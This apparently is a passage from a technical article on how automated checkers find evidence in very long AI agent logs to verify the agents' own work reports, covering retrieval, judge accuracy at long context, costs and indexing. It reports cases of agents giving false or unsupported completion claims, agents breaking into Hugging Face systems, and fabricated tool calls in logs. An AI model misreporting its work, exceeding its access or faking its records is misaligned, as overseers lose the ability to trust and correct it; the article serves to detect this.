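# Finding evidence in very long agent logs to check an agent's claims

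## What the checker looks for and where it lies

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in repeated steps and acts through tools such as a command shell, a file editor or a web browser. People now give agents jobs that take hours, such as porting a program to another language, auditing a household's subscriptions or researching a question across dozens of websites. When the agent stops, it writes a report of what it did, and that report is often all that anyone reads. Testing the report means searching the log, the stored record of the run, for the entries that bear on each statement. A checker does this automatically. It takes a statement and a log and returns a verdict, which usually comes from a language model inside the checker, called the judge. A person could check a run of twenty steps by eye, but in a run of several thousand, the relevant entries may make up less than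 a thousandth of the text, and finding them becomes the hard part.

### How a run becomes a log

An agent runs in a loop. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop from about 4,300 sessions of 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. The user types a request, and the model issues one or more tool calls, such as a shell command that runs a test. The computer executes the calls and returns their output to the model as new text, and the model issues its next call. A step is one invocation of the model together with the tool calls it makes. The loop ends when the model returns an answer instead of another call.

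Both programs save all of this by default. Each log entry, or event, has a timestamp. An event may hold a user's message, a remark the agent made while working, a tool call with its full arguments, or the raw text a tool returned. Both vendors encrypt the model's reasoning in the log, so an outside checker can see what the agent did but not why.

A tool call and its output are separate events, so a checker has to match them. In the 143,209 logs behind *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), unique identifiers link each call to its output. The benchmark that supplied those logs also keeps each code repository's state before the agent changed it. Given the final state as well, a checker can compute a diff, a list of the lines added to and removed from each file, without reading the steps in the log.

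A coding agent's log consists mostly of file operations and shell commands. In *AgentLogs* (2026), a collection of 28.5 million tool calls by agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, 39.9% of calls are for viewing, searching and editing files, and 37.4% are for shell interaction. Shell commands matter for checking because they can rewrite a file without leaving any event that looks like an edit.

### Why the report is not evidence for itself

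The agent's report is also in the log, normally as the last event. A checker that accepted it as evidence would be using a claim to confirm itself. The report can be wrong even when the agent did not intend to deceive. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 sampled reports. They describe many cases in which the agent had really done most of the work. One agent created four todo files and reported that the number of pending todos had gone from 6 to 14, but the directory listing showed 10. Another pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the successful health check was for an older version of the code, and the new build had not yet started.

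Compaction is another reason to check an agent's report of a long run. When the text nears the limit of the model's context window, the most it can take in at once, the agent program replaces the older part with a summary and continues. Zhu and colleagues found compaction in 9.7% of sessions, and it happened an average of 3.7 times in those sessions. An agent that writes its report after several compactions may be relying on a summary of a summary to describe its first hours of work.

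In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) tested checkers on 2,586 criteria that human annotators had marked as met or unmet across 100 runs of a personal-assistant agent. A judge that read only the agent's answer scored 0.65 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. Their own checker, SAURON, which searches the log and the final state of the files and databases, scored 0.96 with the same underlying model. The two systems also differ in other ways, so access to more evidence does not explain the whole gap. But two other checkers that inspected the final state and not the log scored 0.92 each, which suggests that most of the gain comes from checking any evidence beyond the agent's answer.

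The agent's own messages are evidence when the claim is about what it said or planned, such as that it warned the user or planned to skip a file. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) include this distinction in the rules for their benchmark of software-engineering logs. Under these rules, claims about plans, refusals and conclusions rest on the agent's message. A claim that an action was complete needs the successful output of the matching tool call, and a call with no confirmed result proves only an attempt.

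### Claims, evidence passages and verdicts

A claim is one checkable statement from the report. "I fixed the cache bug and all tests pass" contains two claims. An evidence passage is a part of the log that suffices, alone or with others, to support or contradict a claim. Several research groups use nearly the same definition. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well systems remember agent runs, defines the "needle" as the smallest set of turns that contains everything necessary to answer a question. Sun and colleagues require that removing any unit leave at least one necessary fact without support. *HANSEL* (2026), which deals with web agents, counts a step as an evidence step if a reader needs its content, or the page it shows, to trace how the agent reached its answer. Requiring a small set makes the definition useful, because the whole log would always suffice.

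How much evidence is enough to support a claim is partly a convention. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported that the command `npm install` had generated a lock file. The log showed that the file didn't exist beforehand and that the installation then succeeded in the same directory. The human annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file. An automatic detector flagged it because no later event confirmed that the file existed. Both readings are defensible, and a checker has to use one of them.

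The evidence must also fit the claim. Yang and colleagues ask that it match the claim's object (the component), conditions and state (the version). One agent tested a rebuilt plugin against a mock client, saw it initialise in 19 milliseconds and assured the user that it would start normally. It hung the next time the user tried it. The test was good evidence only that the plugin could start with a mock client, which is a narrower claim than the one the agent reported.

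A claim can receive one of three verdicts. It is *supported* if the evidence establishes it at its full scope, *contradicted* if the evidence shows it to be false, and *unsupported* if the evidence does neither. Yang and colleagues distinguish contradicted claims from unsupported ones and note that a lack of support does not make a claim false. They also set aside 56 of 395 disputed claims because they could not determine from the surviving records what state the work had been in. SAURON has only two verdicts, met and unmet, and marks any criterion still open when the search budget runs out as unmet.

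An "unsupported" verdict is therefore ambiguous. The agent may have had no basis for the claim, or its basis may have been outside the log. The log may also contain the supporting passage, but the checker may never have shown it to the judge. This is a retrieval miss, which is the checker's error rather than the agent's.

Retrieval is the selection of parts of the log for the judge to read, and two numbers describe how well it works. If $E$ is the set of evidence passages a claim needs and $R$ is the set of passages that retrieval returns, then

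$$\text{recall} = \frac{|E \cap R|}{|E|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap R|}{|R|}.$$

Suppose checking a claim requires two events from the log, and a search returns ten events, including only one of those two. Recall is 0.5 and precision is 0.1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. When precision is low, the judge has to read irrelevant events, which takes time and may distract it. When recall is low, the judge lacks evidence it needs. For a claim that compares two measurements, a recall of 0.5 may be no more useful than a recall of zero, because the judge needs both measurements to compare them.

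Precision and recall also apply to verdicts and flags, where the two can differ widely. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, had a model search 50 failed agent runs for those in which the benchmark itself was at fault. After one pass, its precision was 1.00 and its recall 0.05. Every flag was correct, but the model missed about 95% of the runs it was looking for, which an audit of the flags alone would not have revealed.

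Published figures for finding evidence are sometimes more lenient than recall. Sun and colleagues report an evidence hit rate, which counts a success when a model finds one correct passage, even if the claim needs two. Even by this measure, the average hit rate for three models that read the full history fell from 0.667 on the shortest third of the logs to 0.422 on the longest third.

### How long the logs are

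Much of the research on automatic log reading has used logs that fit easily into a modern context window. Raj and colleagues compared five collections of failed runs, whose median log lengths, in tokens, span two orders of magnitude. A token is a word or a piece of one, here about four bytes of text.

| Collection | Kind of run | Runs | Median tokens | Median size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Several agents answering questions together | 126 | 2.4K | 8.9 KiB |
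| AgentRx | Retail customer service | 29 | 7.2K | 23.9 KiB |
| TELBench | Web research | 33 | 39K | 144 KiB |
| TRAIL | General questions and software fixes | 148 | 100K | 430 KiB |
| MegaRCA-Mix | Long tasks from many benchmarks | 50 | 286K | 1.05 MiB |

The last row includes configuration files, test outputs and other artefacts as well as the agent's own steps. The median record in the largest third of that collection is 3.40 MB, or nearly 900,000 tokens at the same ratio of bytes to tokens.

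The number of turns in a log is a poor predictor of its length in tokens. In AMA-Bench, the logs of game-playing agents average 150 turns but only 15,000 tokens, because each move returns a few lines. The logs of agents that answer open-ended questions with web and file tools average 41 turns and 289,000 tokens, and the longest of these logs has 997,000 tokens.

Most everyday sessions are short, but a few are very long. Those collected by Zhu and colleagues have a median of 25 tool calls, a mean of 101 and a 99th percentile of 1,438. *AgentLogs* reports an average of 45.6 calls per session. Benchmark runs can be much longer. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 20 software projects, such as rewriting the server-management system Kubernetes in another programming language, and its median run takes 2,347 steps.

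Token counts for runs like these are much larger than the logs, because the agent program resends the accumulated context to the model at every step and the count includes each resending. Desai and colleagues report a median of 7.6 million tokens, a mean of 27.2 million and a maximum of 877 million. Text written by the models makes up about 0.5% of the total. In a typical step in *TraceLab*, the model rereads about 119,000 tokens, receives 875 new ones and writes 214. At that rate, a run of 4,000 steps would process about 476 million tokens and leave a log of about 4.4 million. A checker has to search only the log, but even that is more than most models can read at once.

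Several agents working together can leave far more records than one agent. After agents running on OpenAI models broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026, investigators went through more than 70,000 agent messages and files to reconstruct what happened. According to Raj and colleagues, the investigators had to read the record repeatedly, and each time they found evidence they had missed before.

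The evidence is also spread almost evenly through the log. In a sample of 720 questions from AMA-Bench, 21.4% of the supporting evidence was in the first fifth of the log, 62.9% in the middle three fifths and 15.7% in the last fifth. A checker that read only the first and last fifths would miss most of the evidence.

### One invented run and four kinds of claim

In an invented example, a coding agent is asked to speed up a web service's cache. It works for 4,000 steps and leaves a log of 1.2 million tokens. That is 300 tokens per step, between the roughly 190 per turn in AMA-Bench's software runs and the roughly 1,100 in *TraceLab*. The agent's report makes 12 claims, four of which are that all 212 tests pass, that latency fell from 840 ms to 310 ms, that the migrations folder was not changed, and that a test named `test_cache_race` had failed before the agent began. All four are true and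 can be shown to be true, so any verdict other than "supported" is the checker's mistake.

Where to look depends on the claim. Sanayei and colleagues sort criteria by whether they concern the outcome, the process or the consistency between the two. The checker can judge outcome criteria from the final state of the files, but it needs the log for process criteria and both sources for consistency criteria. The number of passages a claim needs and how they relate to one another matter just as much for retrieval.

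The evidence for the claim about the tests lies in **one passage**, at step 3,980, where the agent ran the full test suite and the output showed 212 passes and no failures. The checker needs both the call and the output, because the call shows that the agent ran the whole suite and not just a convenient part of it. The passage is hard to pick out because the log contains 46 earlier runs of the same suite, with nearly identical text and various numbers of failures. Only the last run tested the finished code, and it did so only because the agent had already made its final edit to the source, at step 3,958. The checker also needs the complete output. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that filtered a code-quality tool's output down to its summary line, which listed 236 files checked and no fixes applied, and then announced that all was clean. A later run found a formatting error and showed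 that the same summary line can appear next to error messages.

**Some claims require comparing several passages.** No single event shows that latency fell. The benchmark output at step 145 gives 840 ms, the one at step 3,902 gives 310 ms, and the judge needs both. It also needs the two commands, because a drop from 840 to 310 means little if the second measurement used a lighter load or a different percentile. Such claims are common. In the AMA-Bench sample, 72.2% of the questions required evidence from several places, and the average question took 3.38 pieces. Sun and colleagues' benchmark never needs more than two, because annotators had to narrow any finding that took more. In one of Sanayei and colleagues' cases, an assistant had saved a spending report with an Amazon total of $1,147. The figure looked unremarkable until the checker read the account data in the log, which came to $1,832.48.

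**An order of events.** The claim that `test_cache_race` had failed before the agent began is about the code as the agent found it. The failing output at step 22 supports this claim only because the agent first changed a file at step 61. The same test fails in nine later outputs that look just like the one at step 22, but they don't support the claim because the agent might have caused those failures itself. So the checker needs the position of each event as well as its content. SAURON handles a similar criterion, that an assistant consulted a bank account before reporting a total, by locating both events and comparing their positions in the log. If the agent in the invented run had first run the test after its first edit, the log would not have settled the claim, and the checker would have had to run the test on the starting version of the code. A pass there would still have left some doubt,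 because tests for race conditions tend to fail only some of the time.

**The absence of an event.** The claim is that the migrations folder, which holds the scripts that alter the structure of the service's database, did not change. A single write to the folder would contradict this, but no single passage in the log can support it, so the checker has to account for all 4,000 steps, including shell commands. For example, a formatter that the agent ran over the whole repository could have rewritten a migration script without the folder's name appearing in the call. A search for changes to the folder can therefore come back empty either because the claim is true or because the search was careless.

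If the starting state is still available, the checker can settle the claim without reading the log by comparing the folder at the beginning and at the end with a diff, which is one short operation. An empty diff would not prove a stronger claim, such as "I did not touch the migrations", because the agent could have edited a script at step 1,200 and restored it at step 1,300. The checker would have to read the log to rule that out.

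Claims of completeness are similar. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents folders of files to review and tested claims that the agent had read every file. For each file, the researchers first identified the lines that occur nowhere else in the folder. They counted a file as touched if at least one of those lines appeared in the output of a tool call; the file's name in a command was not enough. A single untouched file contradicts the claim. Confirming that a file is untouched requires searching every tool output, but an ordinary program can do this without a judge because the search is for exact text.

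## Giving the judge the whole log

The simplest way to check a report is to put the whole log and all the claims into one prompt and ask the judge for a verdict on each claim. This avoids having to build an index or guess which search terms will find the evidence. Recall is 1 because the judge receives every event, but precision is close to zero. In the invented run, the two benchmark runs behind the latency claim take up about 600 of 1.2 million tokens, or 0.05% of what the judge has to read.

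Giving the judge the whole log may still be worthwhile for claims that a search handles badly. A judge that reads every event will come across the formatter, which a search for the migrations folder would miss, and may recognise what it could have done. The judge also sees the events in order, which it needs to check the claim about `test_cache_race`. Retrieved passages show that order only if they include step numbers and the first edit is among them.

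### What a judge gains from seeing every step

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measures how much seeing an agent's steps helps a judge. In a simulated customer-support desk, a scripted agent handles each refund request in six steps, from verifying the customer to writing the reply. A program takes a correct run, makes one edit at a known step and replays the result, so each faulty run has a matching correct run. In 200 of the 300 faulty runs, the final reply stays the same. For example, the agent pays the right refund but never checks the customer's eligibility.

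Two of the judges used the same model, Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters. One saw only the customer's request and the agent's reply. On the four types of fault that leave the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, which looks like partial success, but it flagged their clean twins just as often. The other judge read every step, with an instruction to check each one. It flagged all 200 of those faults and none of the 100 clean runs. (With only 100 clean runs, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 3.6%.)

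The results also depended on the instruction and the model. When Mohammadi gave the same model every step but asked only about the reply, the gap between its flag rates on faulty and clean runs was 69 percentage points instead of 100. An 8-billion-parameter model given every step flagged every clean run as faulty.

Even the successful judge did badly at the task closest to checking a report. One fault type adds an invented promise to the agent's reply, using one of four wordings. The judge flagged one wording every time, but flagged the other three combined in only 1 of 42 cases. It had the whole log and a general instruction to look for faults, but it rarely compared the agent's statements with the evidence. A checker that gives the judge a list of claims at least makes that comparison explicit.

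These runs are only six steps long, so the experiment tests full reading under the easiest conditions. A judge that can go through six steps one by one may not be able to do the same with 4,000.

### How accuracy changes with length

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on complete agent runs of different lengths. Its benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, has 1,171 pairs of runs. The runs in each pair attempt the same task with the same tools, and the judge picks the better one, so guessing gives 50%. About 70% of the runs are ordinary attempts by various models. Most of the others contain planted errors, such as a forgotten budget limit or a claim to have used a tool the agent never called. A panel of language models chose the correct answers, and two people who separately judged 291 of the pairs mostly agreed with each other.

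The best judge, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, averaged 70.0%. Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens and fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. It fell most steeply for general-purpose language models, which read both runs in one prompt. Models trained to score one run numerically read half as much text at a time, and their accuracy declined more gradually.

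The result above 32,000 tokens is weaker than it sounds. No run in the benchmark is longer than 29,622 tokens, and the average pair is about 13,000 tokens even in the group with the longest runs. Few pairs can therefore exceed 32,000, and those that do probably involve harder tasks as well as more text. The language-model judges were also more accurate on runs of more than 30 turns (65.8%) than on runs of up to five (60.2%), and they did better still on runs of 16 to 20 (71.8%). A judge that simply failed to take in a long input would score about 50%, so scores below that suggest either a consistent preference for the worse run or too few pairs for a reliable figure.

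In the benchmark's long runs, judges often failed to penalise a safety violation at the end if many harmless turns came before it. They could miss a false claim in the same way. For example, an agent might claim it left a folder alone even though one command touched it after thousands of harmless ones.

Experiments that keep the task fixed and change only the length give clearer evidence. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant essays into short mathematics, general knowledge and programming problems, between the necessary information and the question. They separately tested whether the models could still find the information and the question by asking them to copy both word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, copied both exactly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems,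 but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

Blank space also hurt performance. In one example, the prompt states that x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, and asks for x3. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model correctly worked out that x2 was 100, then said it could not determine x3 because it did not have the value of x2. A judge that reasoned this way about a log would return "unsupported" even though it had the evidence.

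Du and colleagues then masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. The only difference from the short problem was the distance between the evidence and the question. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list of 50 fell from 97% to 47%. In another test, they put the evidence right next to the question, with the blank space before both, and accuracy still fell by up to 20%.

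Larger commercial models held up much better. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no mistakes on the addition task with 30,000 blank tokens. On school mathematics, GPT-4o lost 7 points at that length and Gemini gained 6. The size of the loss depends on the model and the task, so a figure for an 8-billion-parameter model should not be applied to a current one.

Du and colleagues also tried a remedy that a judge could use. The model first copies out the relevant passages, then gets a new prompt containing only those passages and the question. On school mathematics problems padded with about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B, another small open model, from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o, tested on answering questions from a large set of documents, gained at most 4 points. A judge could copy out the relevant events from a log, with their step numbers, before deciding on a claim.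 But it would have to find those events itself, and its decision would not take into account any it failed to copy. Du and colleagues deliberately made the evidence easy to find by keeping it in one block, and they note that accurate retrieval is hard in many real tasks.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tests something closer to the choice between a whole log and a few retrieved passages. It asked models each of 306 questions about long chat histories twice, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. Letting the models reason before they answered improved their scores on both versions, but they still did better with the short one. Chroma works on retrieval for AI applications, so it has an interest in the outcome, but it released the code for its experiments.

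The Claude models had the widest gap, largely because they declined to answer when unsure. One question was how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly replied that the dates were not in the chat history. A checker that made this mistake would mark a supported claim "unsupported" even though the evidence was in its input.

Passages that resemble the evidence make the problem worse. In a long text, Chroma hid a sentence about the best writing advice from a college classmate, then added distractors about a professor's advice or the classmate's worst advice. One distractor reduced accuracy, four reduced it further, and the loss grew with the length of the text. Coding logs are full of such distractors. In the invented run, 46 earlier runs of the test suite look almost the same as the one the judge needs.

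Chroma also found that accuracy fell faster with length when the question and the answer were less similar in meaning. It cites AbsenceBench, a separate test of whether models notice missing text, where performance also declines as the input grows. Both findings suggest that the claim about the migrations folder would be hard to check in a long log, because the evidence against it might be a formatting command with no obvious connection to migrations.

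Rearranging the log doesn't reliably fix the trouble, although earlier work attributed it mainly to the position of the evidence. *Lost in the Middle*, by Liu and colleagues, showed that models have more difficulty with evidence near the middle of a long input than at its beginning or end, as Du and colleagues recount. This would be a serious problem with agent logs, since most of the evidence in AMA-Bench lies in the middle three fifths. But Chroma placed its hidden sentence at 11 positions and found no notable difference, and Du and colleagues found losses even with the evidence in the best positions.

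These experiments don't show how much of the decline remains in the models of late 2026, because none of them tested those models. The judges in Plan-RewardBench include GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the other two groups used older models. Large models did better in Du and colleagues' tests, which gives some reason to expect progress. A window of a million tokens is weaker evidence, because it means only that the model accepts that much text. For real agent logs, the closest measurement comes from Sun and colleagues, who found a lower evidence hit rate on longer logs.

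A developer can use Mohammadi's method to test how well a particular judge handles long logs. The developer takes long logs of the kind the judge will see, changes one event in each, and compares the judge's verdicts on the original and altered versions. Alternatives to full reading also lose evidence. Full reading was a strong baseline in AMA-Bench, and Sanayei and colleagues compared SAURON with it.

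### What a full reading costs

Suppose that the log has $L$ tokens and the report has $n$ claims, and that retrieval would give the judge $k$ passages of $p$ tokens for each claim. The instructions and the claims themselves are short enough to ignore. The number of input tokens is then

$$T_{\text{together}} = L, \qquad T_{\text{separately}} = nL, \qquad T_{\text{retrieved}} = nkp.$$

For the invented run, reading the log once for all 12 claims takes 1.2 million tokens, and reading it separately for each claim takes 14.4 million. Reading five 800-token passages for each claim takes 48,000 tokens in total, a twenty-fifth of one full reading, not counting the work of building an index and running the searches.

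The formulas also show when retrieval costs more than reading the whole log. With the same 12 claims and five passages each, any log shorter than 48,000 tokens is cheaper to read whole. The median log is below that length in three of the five collections that Raj and colleagues compared. With the 1.2-million-token log, the checker could retrieve 125 passages per claim before it reached the cost of one full reading, so a checker that stops at five to save money could retrieve many more and still spend less than a full reading costs.

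Asking about each claim separately lets the judge concentrate on one thing at a time, but none of the experiments above tested whether this improves verdicts on long logs. The extra cost depends heavily on prompt caching. With caching, the provider stores the processed form of the opening part of a prompt, and later prompts that begin with the same text reuse it at a discount. The checker therefore puts the log first and the claim last. If $P$ is the normal price per input token, $w$ the multiplier for storing the text and $r$ the multiplier for reusing it, $n$ separate questions cost

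$$C_{\text{cached}} = PL\,\bigl(w + (n-1)\,r\bigr).$$

According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, $w$ is 1.25 for a cache that lasts five minutes and 2 for one that lasts an hour. The usual value of $r$ is 0.1, but for Claude Opus 5.5 it is 0.05. With the five-minute cache, asking Opus 5.5 twelve questions therefore costs 1.25 + 11 × 0.05 = 1.8 times as much as one full reading, instead of 12 times.

Anthropic's *Models overview* lists input prices per million tokens of $8 for Claude Fable 5.2, $4 for Opus 5.5 and $2 for Sonnet 5.5. Reusing cached text with Fable 5.2 costs $0.20 per million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic charges the same rate for long and short prompts with all three models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a base price of $10 per million tokens, which doubles for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, the price list for the same model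 on Amazon's cloud, gives a price for long prompts of $25 per million tokens to store and $2 to reuse.

The table shows the input cost of one run at these prices. The whole log is too long for any of these models, so the costs are for a checker that splits it into two prompts of 600,000 tokens each. Splitting the log does not change its total number of tokens.

| Model | All claims together | Each claim separately | Separately, with caching | Retrieved passages |
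|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9.60 | $115.20 | $14.64 | $0.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.80 | $57.60 | $8.64 | $0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.40 | $28.80 | $5.64 | $0.10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $24.00 | $288.00 | $56.40 | $0.48 |

The cached figure for Fable 5.2 assumes the standard multiplier of 1.25 for storing text. For GPT-6 Astra, retrieval cuts the cost by a factor of 50 rather than 25, because short prompts also avoid the surcharge. A checker could also avoid the surcharge when reading the whole log by splitting it into five prompts of 240,000 tokens. These would cost $12 in total, half as much as two prompts of 600,000 tokens.

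Caching removes most of the extra cost of asking separate questions, but retrieval from this log is still far cheaper than a full reading with the same model. Before counting the judge's output, a full reading costs about 25 times as much as retrieval. Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, so if it writes 500 tokens for each of the 12 claims, the output adds $0.12 to either method and the ratio falls to about 16.

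The choice of model can affect the price more than the choice of method. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* gives a price of $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Haiku could read the entire invented log in 13 prompts for about $0.12, less than Opus 5.5 would cost for the retrieved passages alone. But the 8-billion-parameter judge flagged every clean run, so a small, cheap model may not read well enough to be trusted with the verdicts.

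For a single important run, even $57.60 may be trivial compared with the harm a wrong verdict could do. But a developer who uses a judge to reward good runs during training may need verdicts on thousands of reports. For 10,000 runs like the invented one, Opus 5.5 would cost $48,000 if it checked all of a run's claims together and $576,000 if it checked each claim separately. Caching would reduce the second figure to $86,400. Giving the judge retrieved passages instead of the whole log would cost $1,920.

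Anthropic takes a further 50% off for batch processing, in which the customer submits many requests together and collects the answers later. The discount also covers cached text, so the $86,400 could fall to $43,200. But requests in a batch may run more than five minutes apart, and the cached log would then expire before the judge had used it. With the one-hour cache, the discounted total is $61,200. Most training runs are also much shorter than 4,000 steps, and the cost of reading the whole log falls in proportion to its length.

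### Waiting time and logs that do not fit

A model has to process the whole prompt before it can begin its answer. If $s_{\text{in}}$ and $s_{\text{out}}$ are the speeds at which it reads and writes, in tokens per second, and $m$ is the length of the answer, the waiting time for one prompt is roughly

$$t \approx \frac{L}{s_{\text{in}}} + \frac{m}{s_{\text{out}}}.$$

At an assumed reading speed of 10,000 tokens per second, the judge would take a minute to read a 600,000-token prompt before starting its verdict, but less than half a second to read the 4,000 tokens retrieved for one claim. Actual speeds vary, and Anthropic describes them only in relative terms, with Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 as "moderate", Sonnet 5.5 as "fast" and Haiku 5.5 as "fastest". Anthropic also sells a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price. In its price list, it describes the benefit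 as faster output, which would help little here because nearly all of the tokens are input.

Caching saves time and money, but a prompt can reuse the log only after an earlier prompt has stored it. To get the discount, the checker has to send one question, wait until the log is in the cache, and then send the other 11 together, instead of sending all 12 at once at full price. Batch processing adds to the wait. The longer wait is acceptable for an audit of finished runs, but not for training that can't start the next round until the agent's reward is computed.

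Some logs are too long for the judge's context window. The four current Claude models each have a window of 1 million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1.05 million tokens for that model, with a limit of 922,000 on input. The longest log in AMA-Bench, at 997,000 tokens, is too long for GPT-6 Astra and would leave only 3,000 tokens free in a Claude window. The invented log of 1.2 million tokens is too long for both, and a run of 4,000 steps at the pace recorded in *TraceLab* would produce a log more than four times the size of either window.

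A program that cuts off the excess can leave true claims unsupported. To fit the invented log into 1 million tokens, it has to remove at least 200,000 tokens, or about 667 steps. If it removes the oldest steps, the judge loses the first latency measurement at step 145 and the failure of `test_cache_race` at step 22. If it removes the newest, the judge loses the second latency measurement at step 3,902 and the final test run at step 3,980. If it removes steps from the middle, it keeps all four events, but the judge cannot rule out a change to the migrations folder during the missing steps. Unless a note marks the gap, the judge may not know that steps are missing.

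Splitting the log across two prompts keeps every event, but it separates events that the judge needs to see together. The 840 ms measurement would be in the first prompt and the 310 ms measurement in the second, so neither prompt alone would support the latency claim. A checker that reads a log in pieces needs a way to carry its findings from one piece to the next.

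## Recording and indexing the log

A program can answer many questions about a log without a language model. It can find the last run of the test suite or list every edit to a file, and its accuracy does not fall as the log gets longer. But it needs records with fixed fields, and a raw log is mostly free text.

### From raw text to records

The indexing program first numbers every event in order. This number, called a locator, lets a verdict cite event 8,042 so that a reader can go straight to it. The program also gives each event a type. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fixed list of types that includes tool calls, tool results, file reads, file writes, human approvals and the model's own messages. The type matters because "212 passed" is good evidence in a tool output but poor evidence in a message the agent wrote.

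Next, the program joins each call to its output using the identifier they share. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), already stores them together. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event*, a tool event holds the function's name, its arguments, its result, any error, and how much of the result the software cut off.

The program then extracts the fields that a checker is likely to search. One is the exit status, a number that a command returns when it ends, normally zero if it succeeded. File paths are easy to extract from an edit, because the agent has to name the file it changes. They are harder to extract from a shell command. If the agent has already moved into the migrations folder, a command can edit `0042_add_index.sql` without naming the folder, so the program also has to track the working directory.

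The table shows three records from the invented run: the agent's first edit, a formatter it ran over the whole repository, and its final test run.

| Field | Meaning | Step 61 | Step 2,210 | Step 3,980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `event` | Number of the call | 124 | 4467 | 8041 |
| `output_event` | Number of its output | 125 | 4468 | 8042 |
| `time` | Start of the call | 09:41:12 | 15:07:48 | 19:52:30 |
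| `type` | Kind of event | tool call | tool call | tool call |
| `agent` | Who made the call | main | main | main |
| `parent` | Call that started this agent | none | none | none |
| `tool` | Tool name | edit | shell | shell |
| `command` | Shell command | none | `ruff format .` | `pytest -v` |
| `status` | Exit status or tool status | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `paths` | Files the call names | `src/cache.py` | none | none |
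| `output_ref` | Where the output is | inline | inline | `out/9c41` |
| `diff_ref` | Where the diff is | `diff/3fa0` | none | none |

The last two fields keep large texts out of the main table. blq's *Data Schema Reference* describes how blq, a command-line tool that records commands and their output, does this. blq keeps outputs smaller than 4 KB in the database and writes larger ones to files. It names each file after a hash, a string computed from the content, so it stores identical outputs only once. That would save little space on the 47 test runs in the example, because the test program prints how long each run took, so the outputs differ.

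References save far more space when a log also records every call to the model. Each of those records repeats the whole conversation up to that point, and Meridian Labs' *Database Schema* warns that storage then grows with the square of the run's length. If each of $n$ steps adds $p$ tokens, the total is

$$p(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{p\,n(n+1)}{2}.$$

For 4,000 steps of 300 tokens each, this comes to 2.4 billion tokens, about 2,000 times the length of the log itself, though compaction would reduce the figure. Meridian Labs avoids this repetition by storing each message once in a shared pool and having the records refer to it.

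The `parent` field is for subagents, separate agents that the main agent starts to do part of its work. In a subagent's records, this field holds the number of the call that started it, so a checker can trace a finding in the main agent's report to the subagent that made it. Inspect does something similar with spans, which mark the start and end of a piece of work. Each span has its own identifier and its parent's, so the software can rebuild the tree of spans.

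An agent that expects a check may also tamper with its log. Smyth and colleagues recount that the evaluation group METR examined about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in and found clear evidence of fake tool calls in at least 96. Ng and colleagues propose chaining the events together with hashes. If event $i$ has type $k_i$, time $t_i$ and content $p_i$, its hash is

$$h_i = H(k_i, t_i, p_i, h_{i-1}),$$

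so a change to one event alters every later hash. This exposes a later edit only if someone keeps a copy of the hashes where the agent can't reach it. It does nothing about an event that was false or missing from the start. For that, the records have to come from the software that executes the tool calls, and the agent must not be able to write to them.

### What the indexes answer

A database index is a sorted copy of one field with pointers back to the records, much like the index of a book. It helps a developer who keeps 10,000 runs of 4,000 steps each and needs to search all 40 million tool calls. For a single run, an index makes little difference because a computer can scan every record in a fraction of a second, and most of the benefit comes from having recorded the log in separate fields.

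With the `tool` and `command` fields, a checker can list all 47 runs of the test suite and find the last one, which is the hardest part of checking the claim that all tests pass. It can use the same fields to find both latency measurements and the commands that produced them. With an index on exit status, it can find failed commands, such as the test run at step 22, but agents often hide the status by accident. For example, `pytest | tail -5` normally returns the exit status of `tail`, so the command is recorded as successful even when tests have failed.

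The path index returns every call that names a given file. To find out how the file changed, the checker needs a second table, `changes`, with one row for each new version of each file. Each row holds the path, the event that produced the version, a hash of the new content and a reference to the diff. If the agent made an edit and later undid it, the table has two rows for it, whereas a comparison of the file's first and last states would miss it. The table also shows the order of events. Its earliest row is from step 61, so the failure of `test_cache_race` at step 22 came before any recorded edit.

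The query for every recorded change under the migrations folder is short:

```sql
SELECT step, event, path, diff_ref
FROM changes
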